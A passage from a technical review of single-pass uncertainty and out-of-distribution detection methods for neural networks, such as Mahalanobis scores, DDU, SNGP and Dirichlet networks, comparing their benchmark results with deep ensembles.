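To counter feature collapse, the paper either uses spectral normalization or appends the raw input to the features. In the earlier example, the extractor discards the second number of the input (1, 1000). Appending the input restores that number, so the variance can respond to it. Appending the input is practical for tables with few columns but much less so for images, where pixel distances are a poor measure of similarity.

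A linear layer's variance is not a true distance from the data. It is a quadratic function of the feature vector, so without a constant feature it is zero when all the features are zero, even if no training example was near that point. The RBF kernel in SNGP and DUE avoids this because it depends on the distance between feature vectors, not on their length.

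## Feature-density scores fitted after training

SNGP and DUE replace the output layer and change how the network learns. A simpler approach is to train an ordinary softmax classifier, then fit a probability density to the features of its training examples. Features in a low-density region mark an input as unfamiliar. The methods in this section use the density itself as the score, whereas posterior networks convert feature densities into Dirichlet pseudo-counts.

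### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fitted a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class in an already trained classifier. Each class c has its own mean μ_c, and all classes share one covariance matrix Σ. For an input with features z, the score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

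M(x) = max_c −(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The inverse covariance makes the distance relative to the spread of the features in each direction. If their standard deviation is 3 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a shift of 3 adds 1 to the squared distance in the first direction and 36 in the second.

The justification comes from Gaussian discriminant analysis, which models each class as a Gaussian and classifies with Bayes' rule. With a shared covariance, the class probabilities are a softmax of linear functions of z, as in a neural network's output layer. The term zᵀΣ⁻¹z is the same for every class, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. That term grows as z moves away from the data in any direction, so a distance score, which keeps this term, can detect inputs that softmax confidence misses.

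Lee and colleagues inferred that the features of a softmax network might be Gaussian too. This does not follow, since a softmax layer can also classify features with many other distributions. To check the idea, they assigned each test image to the class whose mean feature vector was nearest, and this was about as accurate as the softmax layer. That accuracy requires the classes to be well separated, but their features need not be Gaussian.

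The plain score did not give the best results. The table shows AUROC for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 89.9% |
| Mahalanobis, final features only | 93.9% |
| With input perturbation | 98.3% |
| With several layers | 98.4% |
| With both | 99.1% |

Input perturbation shifts every pixel by a small step in the direction that raises M, then recomputes M. In the experiments, this separated familiar from unfamiliar images more clearly. It requires a backward pass and a second forward pass, so the detector is no longer a single-pass method. The other addition computes M after each block of the network and combines the values with weights from a logistic regression.

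Lee and colleagues tuned these steps on 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 images from the same OOD source as the test. When they tuned on adversarial images instead, AUROC for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 fell from 98.4% to 84.4% on SVHN and from 98.2% to 82.3% on LSUN. Both results are still better than softmax confidence (79.5% and 75.8%), but much of the detector's lead depended on having images from the OOD source in advance.

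### DDU as an algorithm

Mukhoti and colleagues suspected that Lee and colleagues needed these extra steps because they had placed no constraints on the feature space. Their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), works as follows:

1. Train a softmax classifier with cross-entropy, using residual connections and spectral normalization to discourage feature collapse.
2. Run the training set through the network once. For each class c, compute the mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c of the features, and the class's share π_c of the examples.
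3. For a new input, compute the density q(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c) and the entropy of the softmax output.
4. If the density is below a threshold, treat the input as unfamiliar and do not rely on the softmax output. Otherwise, use the entropy as the aleatoric uncertainty.

DDU can set its threshold from the densities of the training examples, so it needs no OOD data. Mukhoti and colleagues also made two small changes to the network so that it would discard less of its input. They used leaky ReLU, which passes on 1% of a negative value instead of replacing it with zero. Where a shortcut connection shrinks the image, they averaged each block of four pixels, because the standard design uses only one of the four.

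DDU fits a separate covariance matrix for each class, whereas the Mahalanobis detector uses one matrix for all classes. In an ablation, a shared matrix did better only when SVHN was the OOD set. But separate matrices need more data. With the 640 features of a Wide ResNet, each class needs at least 641 examples for its covariance matrix to be invertible, and CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. The fit then needs a correction, such as adding a small constant to the diagonal, and the density depends partly on that correction.

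A two-dimensional example shows how the scores work together. Classes A and B are equally common, with means at (−2, 0) and (2, 0) and a variance of 1 in every direction. The softmax layer has learned the correct class probabilities, so the logit of A exceeds that of B by −4z₁, where z₁ is the first feature.

| Point | Features | Probability of A | Softmax entropy | Log density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
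| Familiar | (−2, 0) | 99.97% | 0.003 | −2.5 |
| Ambiguous | (0, 0) | 50% | 0.693 | −3.8 |
| Distant | (−2, 8) | 99.97% | 0.003 | −34.5 |

The familiar and distant points have the same softmax output, so only the density distinguishes them. The ambiguous point has high entropy and a density about a quarter of the familiar point's. Its density is this high because the classes lie close together. If the means were at (−5, 0) and (5, 0), the density halfway between them would be more than 100,000 times lower than at a class mean, and DDU could mistake an ambiguous input for an unfamiliar one. Ambiguous examples in the training set reduce this risk because they widen the fitted Gaussians.

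### Why DDU keeps two scores

DDU could classify with its fitted Gaussians instead of a softmax layer. Mukhoti and colleagues argue against this because modelling the feature density and predicting class probabilities are different objectives, and one simple mixture model usually cannot be optimal for both. On CIFAR-10, the Gaussians classified almost as accurately as the softmax layer (95.9% versus 96.0%), but their calibration error was higher (4.1% versus 2.2%). The softmax layer can also be temperature-scaled without affecting the density.

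Softmax entropy cannot replace the density either. If an ensemble has the same total entropy on two inputs but more mutual information on the first, the average entropy of its members must be lower on the first. At least one member therefore has lower entropy on the input with higher epistemic uncertainty. The earlier example of two confident but contradictory networks is an extreme case. A single network's entropy on an unfamiliar input depends on how that network extrapolates.

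### Results on standard image sets

Mukhoti and colleagues compared the methods on a Wide-ResNet-28-10, averaging over 25 runs. The table shows AUROC in per cent, with the training set named before the OOD set.

| Method and score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100, SVHN | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, entropy | 94.44 | 89.39 | 88.42 | 77.42 | 81.53 |
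| DUQ, kernel distance | 93.71 | 85.92 | 86.83 | – | – |
| SNGP, entropy | 94.00 | 91.13 | 89.97 | 85.71 | 78.85 |
| DDU, density | 97.86 | 91.34 | 91.07 | 87.53 | 83.13 |
| Ensemble of five, entropy | 97.73 | 92.13 | 90.06 | 79.54 | 82.95 |
| Ensemble of five, mutual information | 97.18 | 91.33 | 90.90 | 77.00 | 82.82 |

DDU did better than the other single-pass methods in every test, and DUQ did not converge on CIFAR-100. DDU roughly matched the ensemble, except on SVHN after training on CIFAR-100, where it had a large lead. Its 0.13-point lead over the ensemble in the first column is smaller than the margins of error. The ensemble was still more accurate, at 96.6% against DDU's 96.0% on CIFAR-10 and 82.8% against 81.0% on CIFAR-100. With ResNet-50, a smaller network, DDU's lead over plain softmax in the CIFAR-10 versus SVHN test shrank from over three points to one.

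The ImageNet test used ImageNet-O, a set of photographs from outside the ImageNet classes that a ResNet-50 had wrongly classified with high confidence. With ResNet-50, DDU scored 71.3%, the mutual information of a three-network ensemble 62.4% and softmax entropy 51.4%. Softmax does badly because the images were chosen to produce confident errors, so the comparison favours any score that does not rely on confidence. The preprint reported 59.4% for DDU and 55.5% for the ensemble, with the same classification accuracy, so the size of DDU's lead seems to depend on details of the evaluation. With VGG-16, which has no residual connections, DDU scored only 54.3% and the ensemble 60.6%.

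### Dirty-MNIST

To test DDU on ambiguous inputs, Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST, which combines the 60,000 ordinary MNIST training images with 60,000 ambiguous ones. To make the ambiguous images, they encoded pairs of MNIST digits with a variational autoencoder, mixed the two codes and decoded the result, which gave images that could be either digit. They drew several labels per image from the probabilities predicted by an ensemble of classifiers, and used the ensemble's mutual information to identify and discard junk images.

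They trained three networks on it and used pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. The table shows AUROC.

| Network | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 84.2% | 71.4% |
| VGG-16 | 84.0% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalization | 83.0% | 99.9% |

Entropy did equally poorly in all three networks because clothing and ambiguous digits had similar entropy. Density separated the two almost perfectly in the ResNet. Clean and ambiguous digits also had similar densities in that network, as they should if density responds only to unfamiliarity.

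They also used the ambiguous digits for active learning, with a pool of 1,000 clean and 60,000 ambiguous images. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled images, while selection by softmax entropy peaked at about 50% because it tends to pick ambiguous digits, whose labels teach the network little. SNGP and DUQ also did clearly worse than DDU, and an ensemble's mutual information did about as well as DDU. When the pool held only clean digits, DDU needed 160 labels to reach 90% accuracy, compared with 155 for the ensemble's mutual information and 245 for softmax entropy. The experiments had no random-selection baseline, so they are better evidence that density avoids entropy's tendency to select ambiguous images than that it finds the most useful ones.

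### Residual connections or spectral normalization

The three networks in the Dirty-MNIST test differ in both architecture and spectral normalization. An ablation on the Wide ResNet separates the effect of the density score from that of the normalization.

| Training set | OOD set | Entropy, no normalization | Density, no normalization | Density, with normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.4% | 96.1% | 97.9% |
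| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.4% | 90.9% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 88.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 77.4% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 81.5% | 78.1% | 83.1% |

Switching from entropy to density accounts for nearly all of the gain in three of the five tests. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, spectral normalization adds about as much as the switch does. Spectral normalization matters most in the last row, where density without it is worse than entropy.

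Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that residual connections might matter more than spectral normalization, because removing the normalization made little difference to the Wide ResNet's density score. In the last row, however, the score dropped by five points. They also report that density in VGG-16 scored only 89.3% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, while a VGG-16 ensemble scored 92.8%. They take this as evidence that density needs a suitably constrained feature space. But VGG-16 is also a less accurate network, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraints.

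In the ablation, Mukhoti and colleagues' unconstrained Wide ResNet reached an AUROC of 96.1% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Postels and colleagues had reported only 74% in 2020 for an earlier density method on the same pair of datasets. Mukhoti and colleagues link that low score partly to the lack of constraints on the features, but their own result means that most of the gap must have another cause.

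### Is density a measure of epistemic uncertainty?

As with distance scores, adding an unfamiliar input to the training set lowers the uncertainty that a density score assigns to it, but only if the input falls in an empty region. A larger dataset does not lower the uncertainty in general, because a density describes where the examples lie, not how many there are. If a researcher collects twice as many examples from the same source and keeps the same feature extractor, an accurate density estimate stays the same everywhere. The density-informed pseudo-counts of Carlotti and colleagues therefore multiply the density by the number of examples.

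Mukhoti and colleagues trained on 10%, 20% and 100% of CIFAR-10 to test the effect of dataset size. The average log density of the test images rose from −1,715 to −1,290 to −325, while softmax entropy changed little. They report a correlation of 0.96 between the negative log density and the mutual information of an ensemble, but it is based on only three pairs of averages. The three densities also come from different feature spaces. Halving the values of all 512 features of a ResNet-18 would raise the log density by 355 even though the network had learned nothing new, so part of the increase may reflect a change of scale.

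On Dirty-MNIST, the log density was about −270 trillion with 1% of the data, −79 trillion with 2% and −1,279 with 10%. The first two values probably reflect a numerical problem. With 1% of the data, each class has about 120 examples, far fewer than the 512 features, so the covariance matrices are not invertible without a correction.

Density also does not account for label noise or the complexity of the relationship between inputs and labels, both of which affect how much a model can learn from its examples. With 100 training examples in a region, the standard error of an estimated class probability is 5 percentage points if the true probability is 50%, but only 1 point if it is 99%, even though the input density can be the same. A few examples may be enough where one class fills a region, but many more are necessary where the classes alternate in narrow bands. A Gaussian process can partly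 account for both factors through its noise variance and kernel length scale.

*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) replaced the class-wise Gaussians with a single Gaussian that ignored the labels, and detected OOD images about as well as the original method. It concludes that the Mahalanobis score does not depend on the classifier's confidence. A score that needs no labels after training can indicate whether an input is unusual, but not how well the model has learned the labels of similar inputs. That makes it sufficient for OOD detection but less useful for choosing which familiar inputs to label next.

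### Reading an earlier layer

Spectral normalization requires anyone with an already trained network to retrain it from scratch. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) instead leaves the network unchanged and fits the density to features from an earlier layer, which retains more information.

The method chooses a layer using two measures from research on neural collapse, the tendency of features from the same class to converge on a single point late in training. The first is the variance within classes divided by the total variance, and a layer counts as collapsed if this ratio is below 0.2. For example, if the within-class variance is 1 and the variance between class means is 9, the ratio is 0.1. The second is the accuracy of assigning each input to the nearest class mean. The method picks the layer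 with the highest accuracy among those that have not collapsed, reduces the dimensionality of its features and fits one Gaussian per class. A new linear output layer with a distribution over its weights makes the predictions.

In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, spectral normalization delayed the collapse until the final layer. Without it, the collapse came earlier, but some layers before the collapse were already about as accurate as the final layer. The ratio is only a proxy for feature collapse, because it measures how the network treats training classes and does not directly measure where the network maps unfamiliar inputs.

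When the task was to tell Dirty-MNIST digits from images of clothing, using the earlier layer raised the AUROC of VGG-16 from 93% to 100%, so density scores can work without residual connections. The same test gives no evidence that spectral normalization helps, since ResNet-18 scored 99% with or without it. Normalization seemed to harm the other half of DDU, which uses entropy to separate ambiguous digits from clean ones. The AUROC for that task was 97% in the network without normalization, 84% in the normalized one and 93% with the earlier layer.

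On CIFAR-10, Jimenez and Katzfuss's method reduced the calibration error of a Wide-ResNet-28-10 from 2.3% to 0.5%, while accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.8%. Temperature scaling achieves much of this improvement, as Mukhoti and colleagues got 0.85% with it on the same architecture. Jimenez and Katzfuss acknowledge that users still have to search for suitable projection sizes, so the method can't yet be added to any network without tuning.

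### Segmentation and object detection

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, which makes ensembles especially slow. Mukhoti and colleagues applied DDU to this task by treating each pixel's feature vector as a separate example and fitting one Gaussian per class, regardless of position in the image. On the Pascal VOC photographs, DDU took 264 milliseconds per image, about the same as a plain network, compared with 876 for an ensemble of three and 1,577 for dropout with five passes. DDU also did best on three measures of whether uncertainty was low where the network was right and high where it was wrong.

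Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, use density to correct the confidence of detectors that locate cars and other objects in three dimensions. These detectors represent each candidate object by a feature vector called a query. The researchers fit a normalizing flow per class to the queries that matched real objects in training. For a new query, its standardized log density d sets the temperature:

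T(d) = T · (1 + γ · tanh(s · d))

T, γ and s are constants. A similar adjustment changes the predicted variance of the object's position and size. With T = 1.5 and γ = 0.5, for example, the temperature can vary between 0.75 and 2.25. DAEDL sets its temperatures in a similar way. Beemelmanns and colleagues report better calibration than with standard corrections for a camera-based and a laser-based detector, including under conditions unlike those in training.

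Density scores did less well in a comparison on medical scans. In *SegWithU*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well uncertainty scores identify wrongly labelled voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. Their own method adds a small module to a frozen segmentation network. The module changes the logits slightly in eight fixed patterns, scaled according to the features, and measures how much the class probabilities vary. It is trained on labelled scans to give wrong voxels higher uncertainty scores than correct ones. The table shows the error rate among accepted voxels, averaged over all possible rejection thresholds, in units of 0.0001 (lower is better).

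| Method | Heart MRI | Brain MRI | Abdominal CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy after temperature scaling | 4.68 | 0.53 | 1.64 |
| DDU for segmentation | 4.66 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| DUQ | 4.78 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| DUE | 3.02 | 0.30 | 1.40 |
| Ensemble | 2.53 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| SegWithU | 2.49 | 0.27 | 0.82 |

DDU performed almost the same as ordinary entropy. Many segmentation errors occur along the edges of organs and tumours, where the image is more ambiguous than unfamiliar, so a density score adds little. The test scans also came from the same collections as the training scans, with no hospital or scanner held out, and the abdominal set contained only ten cases. SegWithU's advantage comes partly from learning from labelled errors, which none of the density methods do. Fu and colleagues did not test whether that advantage holds on a different scanner.

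## How the methods compare with ensembles in independent tests

Most results so far come from the inventors of the method being tested, who also chose the architecture, the OOD datasets and the settings of the competing methods. Comparisons by other groups give a better idea of whether one network can match an ensemble, and show how much the results depend on the set-up. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) warns that single-network methods rely on "a single opinion" and can therefore be very sensitive to the architecture, training procedure and training data.

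### Errors on corrupted images

In many applications, the images still show familiar classes, but noise, fog or darkness makes the network err more often. A useful uncertainty score should then be higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones. Postels, Segu and colleagues tested several single-pass methods for this in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022). They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and corrupted the test images in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity.

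Most of the methods do not output their uncertainty as a probability, so Postels and colleagues measured how well each method's uncertainty score separated wrong predictions from correct ones. They call this calibration, but unlike expected calibration error, it does not compare predicted probabilities with actual frequencies. The table gives accuracy on clean images and the AUROC for this separation on clean and corrupted images together, averaged over five runs.

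| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 88.2% | 78.2% | 61.0% | 76.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 88.5% | 86.6% | 61.5% | 81.8% |
| Ensemble | 91.0% | 85.0% | 62.8% | 82.4% |
| SNGP | 90.3% | 83.3% | 61.1% | 78.8% |
| PostNet | 88.2% | 78.4% | 52.0% | 74.3% |
| DUQ | 86.0% | 77.3% | – | – |
| DDU (density) | 88.4% | 67.3% | 60.9% | 63.5% |

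SNGP was the only single-pass method that beat softmax entropy on both datasets. Its improvement was about three quarters of the ensemble's on CIFAR-10 and two fifths on CIFAR-100. DUQ did not converge on CIFAR-100, as other groups had found.

DDU's density did much worse than softmax entropy. Postels and colleagues explain that a feature vector contains information unrelated to whether the prediction is correct, so an image can have unusual features and still be easy to classify. They add that a density fitted to one network's features ignores uncertainty about that network's weights.

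The result applies to the density score, not to DDU as a whole, because DDU uses density only to filter out unfamiliar inputs and then relies on softmax entropy. The implementation may also have been faulty. In the same study, DDU reached an AUROC of 66.3% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, while its inventors reported 97.9%. Random variation between training runs can't explain a gap of more than 30 points.

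### Road scenes at dusk

Postels and colleagues also tested semantic segmentation of road scenes. They applied the same corruptions to Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, and built a second dataset with the driving simulator CARLA. In the CARLA experiment, they trained the networks on midday scenes. For the test scenes, they lowered the sun in small steps to five degrees below the horizon and added rain at four strengths. The table shows the AUROC for separating wrongly labelled pixels from correct ones.

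| Method | Corrupted Cityscapes | CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 81.5% | 85.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 84.6% | 84.3% |
| Ensemble | 83.5% | 86.3% |
| SNGP | 83.3% | 85.3% |
| DDU (density) | 73.1% | 46.7% |

SNGP almost matched the ensemble's AUROC on Cityscapes. A second measure compares accuracy on the most certain predictions with that of a perfect ranking, and here SNGP slightly beat the ensemble on both datasets (0.759 against 0.751 on Cityscapes and 0.813 against 0.812 on CARLA). The paper reports that SNGP consistently outperformed softmax entropy, but on CARLA SNGP was slightly behind on both measures. Under the more realistic shift, the methods that use the network's predictions had similar AUROCs, and even the ensemble gained less than a point. DDU's density was slightly worse than chance. In the darkest scenes, the networks tended to label the whole sky as a building,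 and the plain softmax network was the most confident in this mistake.

DUQ and PostNet are missing from the table because they did not scale to the task. DUQ failed to converge, and PostNet's training became unstable when its latent space had more than ten dimensions.

### Does distance regularization improve the score?

If these methods work because they preserve distances, stronger regularization should improve their uncertainty estimates. Postels and colleagues varied the strength of the regularization in networks trained on MNIST and tested them on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. They scored the networks with the second measure from the road-scene tests.

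For DUQ, the correlation between this measure and the strength of the gradient penalty was −0.83, so a heavier penalty went with worse uncertainty estimates. The correlation was −0.30 for DDU and 0.58 for SNGP, although both use spectral normalization. Only MIR, an earlier method by Postels and colleagues that trains the network to reconstruct its input, showed a clear benefit, with a correlation of 0.76, but it did worse than SNGP on every corrupted dataset. Postels and colleagues suspect that the distance-based constraints fail because Euclidean distance between images means little.

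They chose the regularization strength that gave the lowest loss on held-out familiar data, and for DUQ the best weight was zero in both the MNIST and the CIFAR-10 experiments. DUQ's CIFAR-10 results therefore seem to come from a version without protection against feature collapse. Anyone who tunes in this usual way may switch the penalty off, because loss on familiar data doesn't measure how well the model separates unfamiliar inputs, which is the penalty's purpose.

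### The feature extractor matters more than the output layer

Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, varied the design of two methods, DUE and their own NatPN. They first trained the feature extractor as an ordinary classifier, then trained it together with the method's output layers. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, averaged over five runs. The OOD detection results are also averaged over five datasets. They use epistemic uncertainty for NatPN and predictive uncertainty for DUE, which has no separate epistemic output in this study.

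| Pretraining | NatPN accuracy | NatPN OOD detection | DUE accuracy | DUE OOD detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 85.8% | 72.4% | 80.0% |
| A tenth of CIFAR-100 | 67.3% | 78.5% | 63.9% | 72.4% |
| All of CIFAR-100 | 76.3% | 76.9% | 76.4% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | 84.2% | 89.1% | 82.4% | 90.2% |

Replacing CIFAR-100 with ImageNet as the pretraining data improved OOD detection by 12 points for NatPN and by more than 8 for DUE. With ImageNet pretraining, the two methods were only about one point apart. Part of the gain may come from the wide range of photographs in ImageNet, from which the extractor learns to represent objects that do not appear in CIFAR-100. NatPN's OOD score also varied with the architecture, from 81.8% with a ResNet-18 to 90.2% with the more recent Swin transformer.

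Constraints against feature collapse had less effect. Charpentier and colleagues attribute most of the protection against collapse to residual connections. Adding a bi-Lipschitz constraint could improve OOD detection on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but made no significant difference on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a set of tissue images. The constraint also made classification less accurate on shifted data. For example, a network trained on grey digits does worse on coloured digits if it has to preserve colour information. Reconstruction training did not prevent collapse in the study's toy examples.

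Changing the weight of NatPN's entropy bonus, its prior number of observations or the kernel in DUE had little effect unless the entropy bonus was very strong, so the choice of prior hardly mattered. Training details had more influence. Both methods improved when the feature extractor and the output layers had separate learning rates, and joint training beat fitting the output layers to a frozen extractor on most measures.

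The study did not include an ensemble. A better feature extractor would also help an ensemble, so these gains do not show that single-pass methods match ensembles.

### Dirichlet networks under attack

Random corruption is milder than a change designed to cause an error. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) attacked four kinds of Dirichlet network, including PostNet, whose inventors were among the researchers. They changed each input within a fixed distance to make the network misclassify it, but did not try to hide the resulting uncertainty. The table shows how well differential entropy identified correct predictions on CIFAR-10, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve.

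| Network | No attack | Distance 0.2 | Distance 0.5 | Distance 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 98.7% | 56.2% | 7.8% | 1.2% |
| Prior network, reverse KL | 92.9% | 60.5% | 37.6% | 24.9% |
| Distilled ensemble | 97.6% | 78.3% | 18.1% | 0.8% |
| Evidential network | 97.9% | 57.2% | 10.2% | 4.0% |

These figures overstate how badly the uncertainty scores fail. On this measure, a random ranking gets a value equal to the fraction of predictions that are correct. A successful attack makes that fraction small, so part of the fall would occur with any uncertainty score.

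The values of S are more direct evidence. In one example, the attack changed the predicted class of a frog image to deer or bird, and S was about as high as for the original image or higher. Kopetzki and colleagues found that no network detected enough of the attacks to make up for its loss of accuracy. PostNet and the distilled network did better against a weaker, one-step attack. The group also designed attacks on the uncertainty estimates themselves, which lowered the uncertainty for unfamiliar inputs and raised it for familiar ones.

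The prior network was slightly more robust than the others, perhaps because its training data also included outliers. All four networks in the comparison output a Dirichlet distribution, so the results do not show whether an ensemble would have been more robust.

### ImageNet results in the probly benchmark

The most recent broad comparison is the 2026 benchmark that accompanies the probly software. Hofman and colleagues tested 23 methods with the same data and base networks, and took most settings from the original papers. Hüllermeier, who worked on the benchmark, had also co-written the theoretical critiques of evidential learning.

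For ImageNet, they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for 20 epochs and repeated each experiment three times. They ranked the test images by total uncertainty for selective prediction and by epistemic uncertainty for OOD detection. The "near" OOD sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, contain objects outside the ImageNet classes, many of which look similar to ImageNet objects. The "far" sets are photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist and close-ups of textures. The selective score is the average accuracy over all rejection rates, and the OOD scores are AUROCs.

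| Method | Selective prediction | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 92.7% | 77.7% | 77.9% |
| Plain network, temperature scaling | 91.4% | 78.8% | 80.3% |
| Evidential network | 90.7% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| PostNet | 87.9% | 54.7% | 56.4% |
| SNGP | 89.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| VBLL | 91.7% | 68.3% | 70.8% |
| DDU | 92.8% | 68.1% | 79.8% |
| Ensemble of ten | 93.5% | 78.3% | 82.0% |

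The evidential network and PostNet did worse than the plain network on all three tests. Hofman and colleagues regard this as further support for the theoretical critiques, which found that evidential losses set S regardless of what the network has learned. The large number of classes may also have contributed to the poor results. Both methods add 1 to the evidence for every class, so to predict one class with 90% probability when the others have no evidence, a network needs 80 units of evidence with ten classes and 8,990 with 1,000. PostNet also had to fit all 1,000 classes into a 16-dimensional latent space.

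SNGP was the best single-pass method in the study by Postels and colleagues, but it did worse than the plain network on every test by Hofman and colleagues. Postels and colleagues measured its uncertainty with the vacuity-like score from the original SNGP paper, while Hofman and colleagues drew 100 sets of logits and applied the entropy decomposition.

DDU had mixed results. Its density did slightly better than the plain network on far OOD images and almost ten points worse on near ones. An unfamiliar breed of dog, for instance, may have features well inside the dense region for dogs even when the softmax output is uncertain. Hofman and colleagues used softmax entropy for the selective test, so DDU's good score there doesn't measure how well the density works.

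The set-up put several methods at a disadvantage. The ten ensemble members started from the same pretrained weights and differed only because of randomness in fine-tuning, which probably made them more alike than independently trained networks. SNGP and DDU had to apply spectral normalization to pretrained weights that, as far as the description indicates, had been trained without it. The ensemble still had the highest score in selective prediction.

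The ensemble's advantage in OOD detection was small, however. Temperature scaling, which changes one number after training, recovered more than half of the ensemble's lead on far OOD images and did slightly better than the ensemble on near ones. It also lowered the selective score. Temperature scaling leaves every predicted class unchanged, but it changes the order in which entropy ranks the images.

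### CIFAR-10 results

On CIFAR-10, Hofman and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch, so the ensemble members had different starting weights. CIFAR-100 served as the near-OOD set, and the far-OOD score is the average of results on MNIST, SVHN, textures and photographs of places.

| Method | Selective prediction | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 99.3% | 87.2% | 91.2% |
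| Evidential network | 98.7% | 86.1% | 89.0% |
| PostNet | 98.9% | 83.7% | 88.7% |
| NatPN | 88.8% | 25.6% | 22.0% |
| DUQ | 99.2% | 85.7% | 90.2% |
| SNGP | 99.1% | 84.7% | 88.4% |
| DDU | 99.5% | 89.9% | 93.5% |
| Ensemble of ten | 99.7% | 90.1% | 92.8% |

DDU matched the ensemble at OOD detection. This independently supports the good CIFAR-10 results reported by its inventors and makes it more likely that an implementation problem caused DDU's low scores in the study by Postels and colleagues. DDU was the only single-pass method in the table to beat the plain network. DUQ scored slightly below the plain network, although Gillis and Trappenberg place DUQ, DDU and DUE in the top tier for OOD detection with little compute. Their rating summarizes published results, many of which come from the methods' inventors.

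NatPN usually gave unfamiliar images lower uncertainty than familiar ones. Shen and colleagues had found the same in their own comparison. NatPN's selective score suggests that the network had not learned to classify well. Its inventors got far better results when they first trained the feature extractor as an ordinary classifier, so the method may be usable but hard to train.

### Active learning and single-network methods

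Hofman and colleagues also used each method to choose which images to label. They started with 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, added 1,000 in each of nine rounds and averaged the test accuracy over all rounds. Their baseline was margin sampling, which picks images whose two most likely classes get similar probabilities from a plain network.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Letter recognition |
|---|---|---|
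| Plain network, random choice | 79.4% | 93.4% |
| Plain network, margin sampling | 81.5% | 95.9% |
| Evidential network | 62.2% | 17.7% |
| PostNet | 79.6% | 88.0% |
| SNGP | 73.9% | 24.1% |
| DDU (softmax entropy) | 81.9% | 95.6% |
| DUQ | 82.4% | 20.2% |
| Ensemble of ten | 84.3% | 95.9% |

On CIFAR-10, DUQ was 0.9 points ahead of the margin sampling baseline and 1.9 points behind the ensemble. It was therefore closer to the baseline, although Hofman and colleagues say it came close to the ensembles. VBLL did about as well as DUQ.

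In the second test, the networks had to recognise letters from a table of measurements. DUQ, SNGP and the evidential network averaged less than 25% accuracy, while a plain network trained on randomly chosen examples reached 93%. Poor choice of examples cannot explain such a gap. The three networks failed to learn the task, perhaps because settings that work for images do not suit a small network on tabular data. Ensembles worked on both datasets without special treatment, a practical advantage that OOD scores on standard image sets do not measure.

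### The choice of uncertainty measure

The results of these comparisons depend partly on the formula that turns a set of predictions into a single uncertainty score. Hofman and colleagues repeated the OOD tests with two alternatives to mutual information. One, the Brier decomposition, uses the squared distance between the individual predictions and their average. The other counts disagreement only when members prefer different classes.

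In separating ImageNet images from iNaturalist images, the ensemble had an AUROC of 81.5% with mutual information, 78.5% with the Brier version and 75.3% with the class-based version. SNGP scored 78.1%, 56.7% and 50.6%. SNGP's sampled predictions nearly always agree on the most likely class, so the class-based measure is zero for most inputs, familiar or not. In selective prediction, the three measures gave similar results.

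The same ten networks also did better with an epistemic score from a credal wrapper. The wrapper takes the lowest and highest probability that the members give to each class and forms the set of all distributions within those limits. The score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in that set. It raised the ensemble's AUROC from 78.3% to 80.0% on near OOD images and from 82.0% to 82.8% on far ones, with no further training. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC on far OOD images rose from 92.8% to 95.2%, which put the ensemble ahead of DDU again.

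A method can do well on a test of epistemic uncertainty without separating it from aleatoric uncertainty. In 2024, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh compared a wide range of methods on ImageNet and found none that separated the two in practice. When a method's aleatoric and epistemic scores largely rise and fall together, a user cannot tell from them whether to collect more data or accept that an input is ambiguous.

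### Large pretrained models

Single-pass methods would be especially useful for large models, which few users can afford to train several times. Most of the results on such models come from the methods' own developers. In 2022, Google's Plex project tried Gaussian-process output layers, among other additions, on large pretrained image and language models. In 2025, Li and colleagues fine-tuned language models with an evidential loss, which tends to cause overfitting and overly sharp distributions. To counter this, they added an information-bottleneck penalty, which limits how much information about the input can pass into the evidence. They reported better results than with earlier methods.

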